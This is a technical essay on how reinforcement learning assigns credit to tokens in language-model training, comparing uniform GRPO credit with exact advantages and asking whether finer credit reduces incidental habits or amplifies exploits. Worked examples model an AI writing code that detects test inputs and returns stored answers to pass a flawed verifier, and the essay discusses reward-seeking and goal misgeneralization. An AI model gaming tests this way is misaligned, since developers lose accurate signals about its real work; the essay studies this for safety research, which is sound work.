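# Does precise token-level credit change which dispositions reinforcement learning instills?

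## How training assigns credit to tokens, and two arguments about its effects

In reinforcement learning, a system makes attempts, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Developers apply it to large language models after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and reinforcement learning adjusts those probabilities. The score usually comes from a verifier, a program or second model that checks the finished response, for instance by comparing the final answer with a known solution or by running code against tests.

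When a whole response gets one score, it is unclear which tokens earned it. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of attempts to solve it, puts responses to hard competition mathematics at 10,000 to 30,000 tokens or more, with a single verdict of right or wrong for each response. The usual practice is to give every token in the response the same credit. This takes little compute and has produced strong reasoning models, but it also rewards many tokens that contributed nothing. A trained model's dispositions are its stable tendencies in situations beyond the training examples. There is a good argument that more precise credit would improve them, and another that it would make them worse.

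### From a score to a change in probabilities

In each round of training, the model samples several responses to a prompt, the verifier scores them, and an optimizer changes the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that some of the sampled tokens become more probable in their contexts and others less. The model then samples responses with the changed parameters in the next round.

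Credit is the number that sets the direction and strength of the push on each token. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_t$ for the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before it, and $\pi_\theta$ for the probabilities that the model assigns under parameters $\theta$. If $J(\theta)$ is the expected reward, the direction in which it rises fastest is the *policy gradient*:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\Psi_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

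The term $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ is the direction of parameter change that most raises the probability of the sampled token in its context. The credit, $\Psi_t$, makes the token more probable when it is positive and less probable when it is negative, and has no effect when it is zero.

The most widely used recipe for reasoning models is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It compares each response with others to the same prompt. For a group of $G$ responses with rewards $R_1,\dots,R_G$, the credit for token $t$ of response $i$ is

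$$\hat{A}_{i,t}=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

The position $t$ appears only on the left-hand side, so credit is uniform. Every token in a response gets the same number, computed from the whole response's reward.

Suppose the prompt is to find the price of a $40 shirt at 25% off, and the model samples four responses. Two end in the right answer and get a reward of 1, and the other two get 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives +1 to every token in a right response and −1 to every token in a wrong one. One right response reads "Okay, 25% of 40 is 10, so the price is 30." The opening "Okay," gets the same +1 as the "10". A wrong response reads "Okay, 25% of 40 is 15, so the price is 25." The subtraction is correct given the earlier mistake, but it gets the same −1 as the mistake.

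### Exact credit, and how to approximate it

A token's exact credit is the expected reward after choosing it minus the expected reward just before the choice:

$$A_t=\mathbb{E}[R\mid x,y_{\le t}]-\mathbb{E}[R\mid x,y_{<t}]$$

Researchers call this quantity the advantage. Both expectations are averages over the ways the current model might finish the response, so exact credit depends on the model as well as the text. A step that rescues a weak model may earn no credit in a strong one. The following comparison of the two rules on the shirt problem uses invented probabilities and treats each piece of text as one token. The chance of a right answer before the response begins is 0.5.

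| Piece of the response | Chance of a right answer after it | Uniform credit | Exact credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Okay," | 0.5 | +1 | 0 |
| "25% of 40 is" | 0.5 | +1 | 0 |
| "10," | 0.9 | +1 | +0.4 |
| "so the price is" | 0.9 | +1 | 0 |
| "30." | 1.0 | +1 | +0.1 |

The exact credits add up to 0.5, the difference between the reward the response received and the reward expected at the outset. Exact credit divides this total among the tokens according to what each contributed.

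Nobody knows these probabilities for a real model, so training methods estimate them or substitute something else. The oldest approach trains a critic, a second network that predicts the eventual reward from a partial response. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) found that critics on mathematical reasoning barely beat chance at ranking alternative next steps. Their own method feeds the partial response back to the model, collects several fresh completions, and takes the difference in average reward between one step and the next. Most steps had little or no advantage over the step before. A third approach scores the steps themselves. In *DeepSeekMath*'s version, a token's credit is the sum of the normalized scores for its own step and all later ones.

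Finally, token weighting keeps the uniform number but multiplies it by a weight for each token, often set by a rule of thumb. For example, *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens* (Lou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shrinks positive credit on tokens that are much rarer than the model's own predictions would suggest. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) objects that many such schemes infer a token's importance from internal signals like uncertainty or attention, without measuring its effect on the outcome. Zhang makes this complaint more generally, arguing that the word "credit" tends to cover three different quantities: how well a step predicts success, how plausible it looks and how much it causally contributes.

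Exact and uniform credit are more alike than the table suggests, because both yield the same gradient when averaged over enough samples. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, list the total reward and the advantage as interchangeable choices of $\Psi_t$. Averaged over everything that could follow a token, the total reward becomes the expected reward given that token. Subtracting the expected reward before the token then gives the advantage. This subtraction doesn't change the average gradient, because the subtracted value was fixed before the model drew the token, and the probabilities of all possible next tokens must sum to one, so an equal push on every option cancels out. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, go through the algebra for language models.

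In the shirt example, "Okay," opens both right and wrong responses, so its +1s and −1s cancel. If only the two right responses happened to open with it, the word would get an undeserved push in that round, and a later round would be as likely to push it back. Exact credit removes this noise and has almost the lowest variance of the interchangeable ways of assigning credit.

The equivalence does not settle the matter, because training in practice departs from the clean formula. GRPO caps how far one update can move a token's probability. It also averages over response length, so each token in a long wrong response gets a smaller penalty than a token in a short one, as Shen and colleagues point out. Token weighting departs further, since a weight that depends on which token the model drew generally changes the average direction of training as well as its noise. If finer credit changes dispositions,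 it must do so through one of these departures or through the noise.

### Finer reward, finer credit, finer selection of computations

Finer credit is different from finer reward, but a developer who intends only the first can easily introduce the second. If a developer grades each line of arithmetic instead of checking the final price, the reward is finer and the model has a different objective. A response with four good lines and a wrong answer may then score fairly well, and the model can also learn to game the step grader. Finer credit keeps the original check and estimates which tokens changed the probability of passing it. *VinePPO* isolated the effect of credit by keeping the reward and training settings of a standard algorithm and changing only the advantage estimate. It reached higher test accuracy for a given training accuracy. This is direct evidence that credit alone can affect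 generalization, though the experiment measured mathematical skill rather than dispositions.

The literature does not always separate credit assignment from changes to the reward. Zhang classes process reward models, which score individual reasoning steps, as a form of credit assignment. Shen and colleagues distinguish changes to the reward signal from changes to the advantage, but list several methods under both. Schulman and colleagues cite an older result on reward shaping that can serve as a test. If the bonus for a step equals the rise in some function of the text so far, and that function takes the same value at every ending, the best policy stays the same. Step scores that meet this condition only redistribute credit, while a judge that scores steps by other criteria can change which policy is best.

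The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) presents fine-grained credit assignment as a remedy for reward hacking, in which a model obtains reward through steps that satisfy the verifier without doing what the developer wanted. But the survey defines this remedy as assigning rewards to local segments of a response, and its leading example is localized feedback. Any improvement may have come from these richer judgments rather than from more precise credit, so the survey is only indirect evidence about the effects of credit.

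Token-level credit cannot directly reinforce one computation over another when both favor the same token. Suppose two routes inside the network favor the token "10": one computes a quarter of forty, and the other uses a learned pattern that discounts in this set of exercises tend to be ten dollars. The token's credit multiplies its gradient for every parameter by the same number, so doubling the credit roughly doubles the growth of both routes. Their relative shares of that growth depend on how the network is wired. Credit can influence the balance only indirectly, by being larger on tokens where one route is more active than the other.

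*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) makes the same distinction between temporal credit assignment, which concerns actions, and structural credit assignment, which concerns individual parameters, and sets the structural kind aside. The essay *The Credit Assignment Problem* describes rule-based learning systems of the 1970s in which small procedures passed credit to one another for useful work, and some accumulated credit by activating good procedures while contributing nothing themselves. Backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients in neural networks, is much harder to exploit this way because it assigns credit according to each part's actual effect on the output. But the recall route does affect the output, so it can still receive credit. If reward shapes the computations behind an answer, as the essay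 *Reward is not the optimization target* holds, then precise token-level credit does not determine which computations reward shapes.

### The case that finer credit spares incidental behavior

Incidental behavior is anything present in rewarded responses that did not help to earn the reward. Lou and colleagues describe correct solutions that contain miscalculations, irrelevant detours and malformed text, all of which later reasoning repaired or bypassed, and they call the reinforcement of such material "positive-credit contamination". The argument from here to dispositions, in its strongest form, runs:

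1. Rewarded responses contain many tokens that had no effect on the reward.
2. Uniform credit pushes those tokens up as hard as the decisive ones. The opposing pushes cancel only on average, and a training run is finite.
3. Exact credit for a token that does not change the expected reward is zero.
4. Pushes on tokens alter parameters that the model uses everywhere, so accumulated pushes can become dispositions.
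5. Therefore a model trained with finer credit will pick up fewer dispositions that its reward gave it no reason to have.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise. If the undeserved pushes are pure noise, habits should probably drift in no particular direction. Drift can still have a lasting effect, just as chance can fix a neutral gene in a small population. Once a phrase has drifted to a probability near one, the model rarely samples the alternatives, so little remains to push it back. More worryingly, clipping or length averaging may give the pushes a consistent direction, in which case the same habit would appear in run after run.

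The third premise holds for exact credit and weakens with each approximation. *VinePPO* uses resampling to assign one number to each reasoning step, so filler inside a decisive step gets the same credit as the rest of the step. Weighting tokens by apparent importance can be worse. Lou and colleagues warn that unreliable tokens sometimes occupy the positions that such rules treat as informative, in which case the weighting amplifies the error it was supposed to remove.

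### The case that finer credit concentrates pressure on exploits

The opposing argument starts with a flawed verifier. An exploit is a step that raises the verifier's score without doing what the developer wanted, such as writing code that recognizes the test inputs and returns stored answers. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) models a verifier that accepts every correct response and some incorrect ones. Expected reward then depends only on how often the verifier accepts responses, regardless of how many accepted responses are correct and how many use exploits.

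1. A flawed verifier pays the same for an exploit as for a correct solution.
2. On a task that the model would probably fail honestly, the exploiting step lifts the expected reward from near zero to near one. Its exact credit is therefore among the largest in the response.
3. Uniform credit gives that step the same number as the filler around it. Exact credit leaves the filler out, so the exploit stands out more clearly in each update.
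4. What training reinforces clearly and often, the model learns sooner and more firmly.
5. Therefore, where verifiers are flawed, finer credit will strengthen exploits and any disposition that produces them.

Moya and colleagues prove that no credit rule that relies on the verifier alone can be guaranteed to detect an exploit and withhold credit from it. The prompts, responses, verdicts, probabilities and gradients recorded in training are equally consistent with two possible worlds, where the correct responses in one are the hacks in the other. An adjustment that reduces hacks in one world therefore reduces correct answers in the other. The theorem applies to exact credit, which is computed entirely from this record. It rules out a guarantee that holds in every case, but does not show that a particular credit rule will fail on a particular task. Moya and colleagues propose adding new information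 through audits that reveal whether some accepted responses are truly correct, which would improve the reward rather than change which tokens receive credit.

The equivalence between exact and uniform credit limits this argument too. Moya and colleagues analyze training along the exact average gradient, which is the same under both rules, and find conditions under which the share of hacks among accepted responses still grows. Flawed verifiers can therefore produce exploits under either rule. The concentration argument adds a claim about the speed and reliability of training, and it applies to the direction of training only when a method deliberately multiplies the credit of decisive tokens.

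The two arguments are compatible, since a single training run could reduce verbal tics and increase test gaming. Both follow from the fact that exact credit goes to the tokens that change the score.

### What each argument predicts

The cleanest test is to train two copies of the same model with the same prompts and verifier, changing only how credit is assigned to tokens. Finer credit tends to speed up learning, so researchers should compare the models at equal reward as well as after equal training. Otherwise, a difference in dispositions may only reflect that one model has learned more.

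In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model *reward-seeking* if it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. If the sparing argument is right, finer credit should reduce reward-seeking where thoughts about the grader are idle remarks in otherwise honest solutions. It would count against this argument if, under a sound verifier, the finer-credit model were just as sensitive to what it believes the grader rewards as the coarser-credit model. If the concentration argument is right, finer credit should increase reward-seeking where guessing what the verifier accepts earns reward. It would count against that argument if both models exploited a planted loophole equally often and were equally sensitive to the grader.

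However, a rise in exploits would not be enough to confirm it. Højmark and colleagues stress that reward hacking and reward-seeking do not imply each other. For example, a model may skip difficult tests out of narrow habit, without considering the grader. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* also considers a model that pursues reinforcement of its current action at the expense of the whole episode. With a single reward at the end, this model behaves the same as one that pursues reward for the whole episode. Their behavior differs when rewards arrive during the episode, but that is a change in the reward. The essay also finds the idea less plausible when each action is a single token.

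*Legible reasoning* is written reasoning that a person can follow and that reflects how the model reached its answer. If the sparing argument is right, finer credit should leave fewer detours and garbled fragments. A finer-credit run whose reasoning became as garbled as it does under coarser credit would be evidence against it. Finer credit doesn't reinforce clarity itself, because an explanation that serves only the human reader has no effect on the score and so gets zero credit. If the concentration argument is right, planning around the verifier will take up more of the reasoning when such planning raises the score, though the prose may still be readable. If the credit on such planning rose while its share of the reasoning stayed the same, that would be evidence against the argument.

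*Goal misgeneralization* is the competent pursuit, in new situations, of a goal that only coincided with the intended one in training. Højmark and colleagues cite a well-known case in which an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run right. The sparing argument predicts that precise credit will reduce goal misgeneralization when the misleading feature merely accompanied success. It predicts no improvement in the coin case, because running right did bring the reward, and exact credit for each step to the right is positive whichever goal the agent is pursuing. The concentration argument predicts that precise credit will make a model rely more heavily on any shortcut that determines the reward. An experiment could test both predictions by training models with the cue and the intended goal together, varying only how credit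 is assigned, and then testing the models in situations where the cue and the goal are separated. If the models followed the cue equally often whether it had merely accompanied success or had determined the reward, both predictions would be wrong.

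## A calculation: one flawed test suite under uniform and exact credit

A small invented example lets us compare uniform and exact credit by hand. A model answers a coding task, and a test suite gives a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. The model makes two independent choices in its response. Early on, it writes a filler phrase such as "Let me think about this carefully" with probability 0.5. Later, with probability 0.1, it writes code that recognizes the test inputs and returns stored answers; otherwise, it makes an honest attempt. This exploit always passes, while an honest attempt passes 40% of the time, with or without the phrase. The expected reward is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46.

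A separate adjustable number, called a logit, controls each choice. A logit $z$ gives a probability of $1/(1+e^{-z})$, so the filler's logit starts at 0 and the exploit's at about −2.2. Changing one logit does not affect the other, which is not true of a real network. To get the credit, training subtracts a baseline from the reward. The baseline here is the true expected reward, 0.46. The calculation omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which would roughly double every figure. Uniform credit is then +0.54 for every token of a passing response and −0.46 for every token of a failing one.

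### The average update

The update to an option's logit is the credit multiplied by the slope of the log-probability of the model's choice with respect to that logit. If the option has probability $p$, the slope is $1-p$ when the model chooses it and $-p$ when it does not. The exploit has $p = 0.1$, so its slopes are +0.9 and −0.1. There are three cases.

| Case | Probability | Slope | Uniform credit | Exact credit |
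|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit, tests pass | 0.10 | +0.9 | +0.54 | +0.54 |
| Honest attempt, tests pass | 0.36 | −0.1 | +0.54 | −0.06 |
| Honest attempt, tests fail | 0.54 | −0.1 | −0.46 | −0.06 |

The exact credit of an honest attempt is −0.06 because choosing it lowers the chance of passing from 0.46 to 0.40. Whether the attempt then passes depends on later tokens, and they get the credit or blame for that. Multiplying across each row and adding up gives the expected update to the exploit's logit:

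$$\text{uniform: } 0.0486-0.0194+0.0248=0.054$$

$$\text{exact: } 0.0486+0.0054=0.054$$

Under uniform credit, each honest pass pushes the exploit down and each honest failure pushes it up. The net effect is an upward push of 0.0054, the same amount that exact credit assigns directly.

Exact credit for the filler phrase is always zero, because the chance of passing is 0.46 both before and after the choice. Uniform credit gives the phrase +0.54 when the response passes and −0.46 when it fails. But half of the passing responses and half of the failing ones contain the phrase, so the slopes of +0.5 and −0.5 cancel and the expected update is also zero.

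The two averages agree in general, for the reason given in the previous section. *ResT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds that dividing by the true standard deviation changes only the length of the expected gradient.

If $h$ is the pass rate of honest attempts, the exploit's expected update is $p(1-p)(1-h)$ under both rules. The update rises from 0.054 to 0.086 on a task where honest attempts pass only 5% of the time, and falls to 0.009 where they pass 90% of the time. Hard tasks therefore reward exploits more strongly, as the concentration argument holds, but this is true under uniform credit too. The formula also has no term for honesty, so a legitimate idea that occurred to the model 10% of the time and guaranteed a pass would get the same 0.054.

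### The noise around the average

Training never sees the average. It sees a batch, here a group of eight responses, and the two rules differ in how far a batch strays from the expected update. Under uniform credit, each response moves the filler's logit by 0.27 or 0.23 in one direction or the other. The standard deviation of the group's average is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5\times0.46\times0.54}{8}}\approx 0.088$$

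Under exact credit, the standard deviation of the filler's update is zero. Under uniform credit, it is larger than the exploit's expected update of 0.054, so in a single round the filler can easily move further than the exploit, even though the exploit always works. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect in general terms: a token with no influence on the result receives a signal that other tokens determined, so its whole update is noise.

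The exploit's own noise hardly changes, from about 0.053 under uniform credit to 0.051 under exact credit. Most of this noise comes from whether a group contains the exploit. About 43% of groups of eight don't, and dividing credit differently within a response can't make up for an action the model did not sample. In such a group, exact credit raises the exploit's logit by 0.006, because honest attempts do slightly worse than the baseline. Uniform credit raises or lowers it depending on how many honest attempts passed.

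Over many updates, the signal adds up faster than the noise. After 100 updates at a learning rate of 0.1 (each update moves the logit by a tenth of the figures above), with the probabilities held at their starting values for simplicity, the exploit's logit rises by 0.54, which takes its probability from 10% to about 16%. The filler's logit drifts with a standard deviation of 0.088, which would typically leave the phrase at 48% or 52%. Exact credit removes this random drift, which is small for one phrase, though a model with thousands of incidental habits will have some that drift much further. The drift also shrinks as the reward becomes predictable. Once the model exploits 90% of the time, the expected reward is 0.94 and the filler's standard deviation per update has halved to 0.042.

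A good baseline removes some of the noise without finer credit. With no baseline, the filler's standard deviation would be 0.120 instead of 0.088, and both expected updates would be the same. *Relative Value Learning* (2026) gives the general result that adding the same constant to the credit throughout a response does not change the average gradient but can increase its variance. Larger groups also reduce the noise, because the variance is inversely proportional to group size. With 64 responses, the filler's standard deviation would be 0.031.

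Some evidence suggests that real updates are this noisy. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) measured how well each new gradient lined up with the running average of earlier ones. The cosine similarity was 0.997 in supervised training, which is close to perfect agreement, and −0.007 in reinforcement learning, which is essentially no agreement. They attribute the difference to a training target that shifts as the model changes, but gradients made up mostly of sampling noise would also produce a similarity near zero. The measurement is therefore consistent with the calculation but does not confirm it.

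In this example, exact credit stops the filler from drifting but barely changes how likely the exploit is to be learned. Credit based on counterfactuals is known to have lower variance. Meulemans, Schug and colleagues prove this in *Would I have gotten that reward?* (2023) for a simplified setting where only the last step earns reward and only the first choice is trained.

### Where concentration comes from

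In a passing response of 20 tokens, uniform credit adds up to 20 × 0.54 = 10.8. Exact credit adds up to 0.54, since each token gets only its own contribution to the change. A method that takes credit away from most tokens therefore shrinks the total, and many methods scale the remaining credit back up to keep the overall size of updates steady. Li and colleagues rescale their token weights to sum to the number of tokens in the response, and Lin and colleagues impose the same condition. The weights in *TIDE*, by Zhang, Min and colleagues (2026), average one, which is equivalent.

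Suppose such a rule starts from uniform credit and moves all the credit to five of the 20 positions, including the one where the model decides whether to exploit. Each of the five then gets a weight of 20/5 = 4. If that weight applies whichever option the model takes, the exploit's expected update is 4 × 0.054 = 0.216.

| Rule | Filler: average | Filler: st. dev. | Exploit: average | Exploit: st. dev. |
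|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform credit | 0 | 0.088 | 0.054 | 0.053 |
| Exact credit | 0 | 0 | 0.054 | 0.051 |
| Uniform credit, weights of 4 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.216 | 0.214 |
| Uniform credit, learning rate × 4 | 0 | 0.352 | 0.216 | 0.214 |

Rescaling the weights in effect multiplies the learning rate by four for the chosen tokens and by zero for the rest. Raising the learning rate fourfold has the same effect on the exploit, but it also makes the updates from the filler four times as large. Any honest step among the five chosen positions also gets the factor of four, so rescaling gives the exploit no advantage over it.

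If a developer adopts the rescaled weights and divides the learning rate by four, the exploit's expected update is 0.054 again. A study that compares rescaled weights with uniform credit at the same learning rate changes both the credit and the effective step size, so a faster rise in exploits could come from the step size alone.

The multiplier is the length of the response divided by the number of tokens that keep their credit. With 500 decisive tokens in a response of 10,000, it would be 20, and the exploit's expected update would be 1.08. Real methods usually rescale less. At the settings Zhang and colleagues use, the largest weight in a response is at most about 7.4 times the smallest. Five favored tokens out of 20 could then have weights of at most 2.8, which would give an expected update of about 0.15, and the filler would keep some of its drift. Some methods don't rescale at all.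 *Hindsight-Privileged RLVR* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses weights between 0 and 1, which can only reduce a token's credit.

Lin and colleagues write that their reweighting keeps the gradient estimate unbiased, but their proof covers only the unweighted estimate. It does not carry over to the reweighted one, because the two have different values in the example (0.216 and 0.054). If the weights are positive and fixed in advance for each choice, every logit still moves in the direction that raises expected reward, but at a different relative speed.

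### Gradient clipping and adaptive optimizers

The factor of four assumes plain gradient descent, where each step is proportional to the gradient. Most training setups include something that breaks this proportionality.

Gradient clipping shrinks the whole gradient when its length exceeds a limit, which Chen and colleagues, for example, set at 1.0. Suppose each of the 20 tokens contributes an arrow one unit long, at right angles to all the others. Under uniform credit, the combined gradient has length √20, or about 4.5. Under exact credit, with five arrows four units long, it is about 8.9. Clipping reduces both to length 1, which leaves the exploit's share at 0.22 under uniform credit and 0.45 under exact credit, so its advantage falls from fourfold to twofold. The exact-credit share is the same without the rescaling, because five arrows of one unit each also give 0.45 after clipping. When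 clipping applies, giving the filler no credit is therefore enough to strengthen the exploit's update, because the filler no longer takes up part of the permitted length.

GRPO separately caps how far a token's probability can move. Shen and colleagues explain that the cap removes the push on a positively credited token once its probability has grown by a set factor. With the common setting of 20%, the push on the exploit stops at a probability of 0.12, a rise of about 0.20 in its logit. The cap takes effect only when training makes several steps on the same batch, because the first step starts from the unchanged probabilities.

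Adaptive optimizers alter the picture more thoroughly. AdamW, the usual choice for language models, divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the typical size of that parameter's gradient:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\varepsilon}$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $m$ a running average of the gradient, $v$ a running average of its square, and $\varepsilon$ a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. (The minus sign is there because the optimizer minimizes a loss, the negative of the reward objective.) If the exploit's logit has its own parameter and its credit is always four times as large, then $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$ both grow fourfold, so the step stays the same and the concentration disappears. Much of the benefit of down-weighting the filler disappears too. A filler weight of 0.1 shrinks the noise and the divisor together, so the phrase drifts as far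 as before. Only a credit of exactly zero, or one so small that $\varepsilon$ dominates, would stop the drift.

In a real network thousands of tokens share each parameter, so the cancellation is only partial. AdamW is also not always necessary for this kind of training. Mukherjee and colleagues compared it with plain gradient descent on three models at two response lengths, and plain gradient descent had the higher average mathematics score in five of the six comparisons. With plain gradient descent, any rescaling of credit would directly rescale the step size. These experiments varied the optimizer and measured accuracy, so they are only indirect evidence about how credit affects dispositions.

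### What breaks the equality

The equal averages of 0.054 and 0 depend on several assumptions, and each fails in its own way.

**Weights that are not true advantages.** Suppose a weighting rule doubles the credit of the filler phrase whenever it appears in a passing response, perhaps because it looks like careful reasoning, and leaves all other credit unchanged. The updates to the filler no longer cancel, and its expected update becomes 0.062, so the model would learn a useless phrase slightly faster than the exploit. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the general problem in their own method. Because their weights depend on the sampled response, subtracting a baseline changes the expected update, and the method optimizes a substitute objective. Weights that do not depend on the response are harmless by comparison. When Li and colleagues gave each token a random weight between 0 and 1 as a control,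 a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51.1 on mathematics benchmarks, against 51.3 with uniform credit. This is direct evidence about credit, but only about its effect on skill.

Credit can also lose its precision if it measures the wrong contribution. Meulemans and colleagues show that if credit measures how much an action contributed to reaching a particular state, and every sequence of actions leads to a different state, the method reduces to the basic high-variance estimator. This applies to text generation because every token is part of the finished response. It is more useful to measure how much a token contributed to passing the tests.

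A critic that estimates the value after each token can introduce a consistent bias. An error in the baseline alone is harmless without token weights, because it pushes equally on both options. But suppose the critic overrates responses that contain the filler phrase, predicting a pass rate of 0.56 instead of 0.46, and is otherwise exact. The phrase then earns a credit of 0.10 each time it appears, and its expected update is 0.025. That is less than a third of the random movement under uniform credit, but it is always in the same direction, so after about a dozen updates the accumulated push exceeds the typical random drift. At the settings used earlier, 100 updates would take the phrase from 50% to about 56%. Further training of the critic may correct the error, but until then token-level credit reinforces the filler phrase, the kind of habit it was supposed to prevent.

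GRPO estimates the expected reward using the group's own mean. That mean includes each response's own reward, so subtracting it in a group of eight removes an eighth of the signal, and the exploit's expected update falls to 0.047. Dividing by the group's standard deviation distorts the update further. Lin and colleagues find that the resulting bias shrinks in proportion to group size and can matter in small groups. But it does not consistently make the filler phrase more or less likely, because the phrase is still unrelated to every reward in the group.

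When tokens share parameters, the two rules still give equal average gradients, because the proof in Chen and colleagues holds for parameters of any kind. But the exploit's and filler's logits no longer change independently. If raising the exploit's logit by 1 also raises the filler's by 0.2, the filler's expected update is about 0.011 under both rules, so exact credit no longer keeps the filler's logit fixed.

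Sharing also carries noise in the other direction, from filler to exploit. If a response has 1,000 independent filler choices like the one above, and each passes on 5% of its movement to the exploit's logit, the exploit's average update under uniform credit is still 0.054, but its standard deviation rises from 0.053 to about 0.15. Under exact credit, the standard deviation stays at 0.051. The accumulated signal reaches twice the accumulated noise after about four updates with exact credit and about 30 with uniform credit. This part of the concentration argument therefore holds even though the average updates are equal. In long responses, exact credit lets the model learn the exploit more reliably, as well as every honest step that raises the pass rate.

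With AdamW, the choice between uniform and exact credit also affects the average step, because the optimizer divides by the typical size of the gradient, which includes noise. For a parameter that carries both the exploit's signal and the noise from the 1,000 fillers, the average step is about 0.34 of the learning rate under uniform credit and 0.73 under exact credit. Removing the noise therefore makes the model learn the exploit roughly twice as fast, even without rescaling the credit.

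## What uniform credit does to incidental tokens in mathematics training

In the calculation above, the updates to a useless phrase's probability were noisy but averaged to zero. Only measurement can show how far such updates cancel in a real model. The usual account of GRPO ignores this cancellation. For example, *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) states that GRPO reinforces the filler in a successful response as strongly as the decisive step.

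Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this account in *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*. They used GRPO to train three of Alibaba's open Qwen models, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. The models generated eight responses per prompt and received a reward only for correct answers. The researchers computed the log-probability of every token in a batch before and after an update.

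Nearly half of the tokens became less likely when their response received positive credit, or more likely when it received negative credit. Cheng and colleagues call this *token flipping*. Right and wrong responses had almost the same proportions of rising and falling tokens, and the changes were of similar size. Flipping largely disappeared when they trained only on successful responses, which suggests that it happens because updates from right and wrong responses affect each other's tokens.

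### How one token's credit moves another

Let $g_j$ be the gradient of token $j$'s log-probability, $A_j$ the credit of the response that contains it, $N$ the number of tokens in the batch and $\eta$ the learning rate. A plain gradient step moves the parameters by $\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_k A_k g_k$. To a first approximation, the log-probability of token $j$ changes by the inner product of that step with $g_j$:

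$$\Delta\log p_j\approx\frac{\eta}{N}\Big(A_j\lVert g_j\rVert^2+\sum_{k\neq j}A_k\,(g_j\cdot g_k)\Big)$$

The term with $\lVert g_j\rVert^2$ is the token's own contribution, and it always has the sign of the token's credit. The sum is the token's coupling with every other token in the batch. If the sum has the opposite sign and is larger in magnitude, the token flips, meaning its probability moves in the direction opposite to its credit.

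To find out which tokens are strongly coupled, Cheng and colleagues look only at the model's last layer, which turns an internal state $h$ into a probability for each possible next token. There the coupling splits into two factors:

$$g_j\cdot g_k\approx(h_j\cdot h_k)\,(r_j\cdot r_k)$$

The vector $r_j$ is the one-hot vector for the sampled token minus the model's predicted probabilities. For two different tokens, $r_j\cdot r_k$ is usually close to zero. For two occurrences of the same token, predicted with probabilities $p_j$ and $p_k$, it is roughly $(1-p_j)(1-p_k)$. This is 0.49 if the model gave each occurrence a probability of 0.3, but only 0.0001 if it gave each 0.99. Strong coupling therefore occurs mainly between identical tokens that the model predicted with low confidence in similar contexts.

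The shirt problem shows how this produces flipping. Suppose two right responses (credit +1) and two wrong ones (credit −1) each contain the word "so" once, and the model gives it probability 0.4 each time. The second factor is then 0.36. Let $h_j\cdot h_k$ be 1 for a token with itself and 0.9 between responses. For a "so" in a right response, the token's own term is 0.36, the other right response adds 0.324, and the two wrong ones subtract 0.648. The total is 0.036, a tenth of the token's own term. If each wrong response used "so" twice, the total would be −0.61, and the word would become less probable even in the right responses.

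Cheng and colleagues checked the mechanism by removing chosen tokens from the training loss, repeating the update and comparing the effect on another token. Including a random set of tokens raised the other token's probability in about 50% of cases, as expected by chance. Including identical tokens that the model had predicted with low confidence raised it in about 75%. These figures were nearly the same whether they updated only the last layer or the whole model. The match was looser for individual tokens, where the two updates changed a token's probability in the same direction about 70% of the time.

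### Which habits survive the cancellation

A habit corresponds to some direction in parameter space. Let $m_i$ measure how strongly the gradient of response $i$ points in that direction, and let $\bar m$ be the average over the group. Because GRPO's credits sum to zero within a group of $G$ responses, the total push in that direction is

$$S=\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i m_i=\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i(m_i-\bar m)$$

Apart from a factor of $G$, this is the covariance between credit and the presence of the direction. Anything equally present in right and wrong responses cancels out. For example, if four of eight responses are right and a phrase appears in three right and three wrong ones, its net push is 3 − 3 = 0, provided the contexts are alike. A formal tone that the model adopts in every response to an easy problem also cancels out, even if it never appears on hard problems, because the credits sum to zero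 within each prompt.

In *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2026) expect this pattern of large individual pushes that average near zero for equals signs, "Answer:" and connectives such as "so". The same cancellation protects good steps in failed responses. In one of their illustrations, two responses both compute 5 × 4 = 20, but only one then adds 3 correctly. The penalty on "20" in the wrong response cancels the reward on "20" in the right one. This protection can fail. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) identifies tokens in failed responses whose penalties lower the probability of correct responses, and reduces those penalties.

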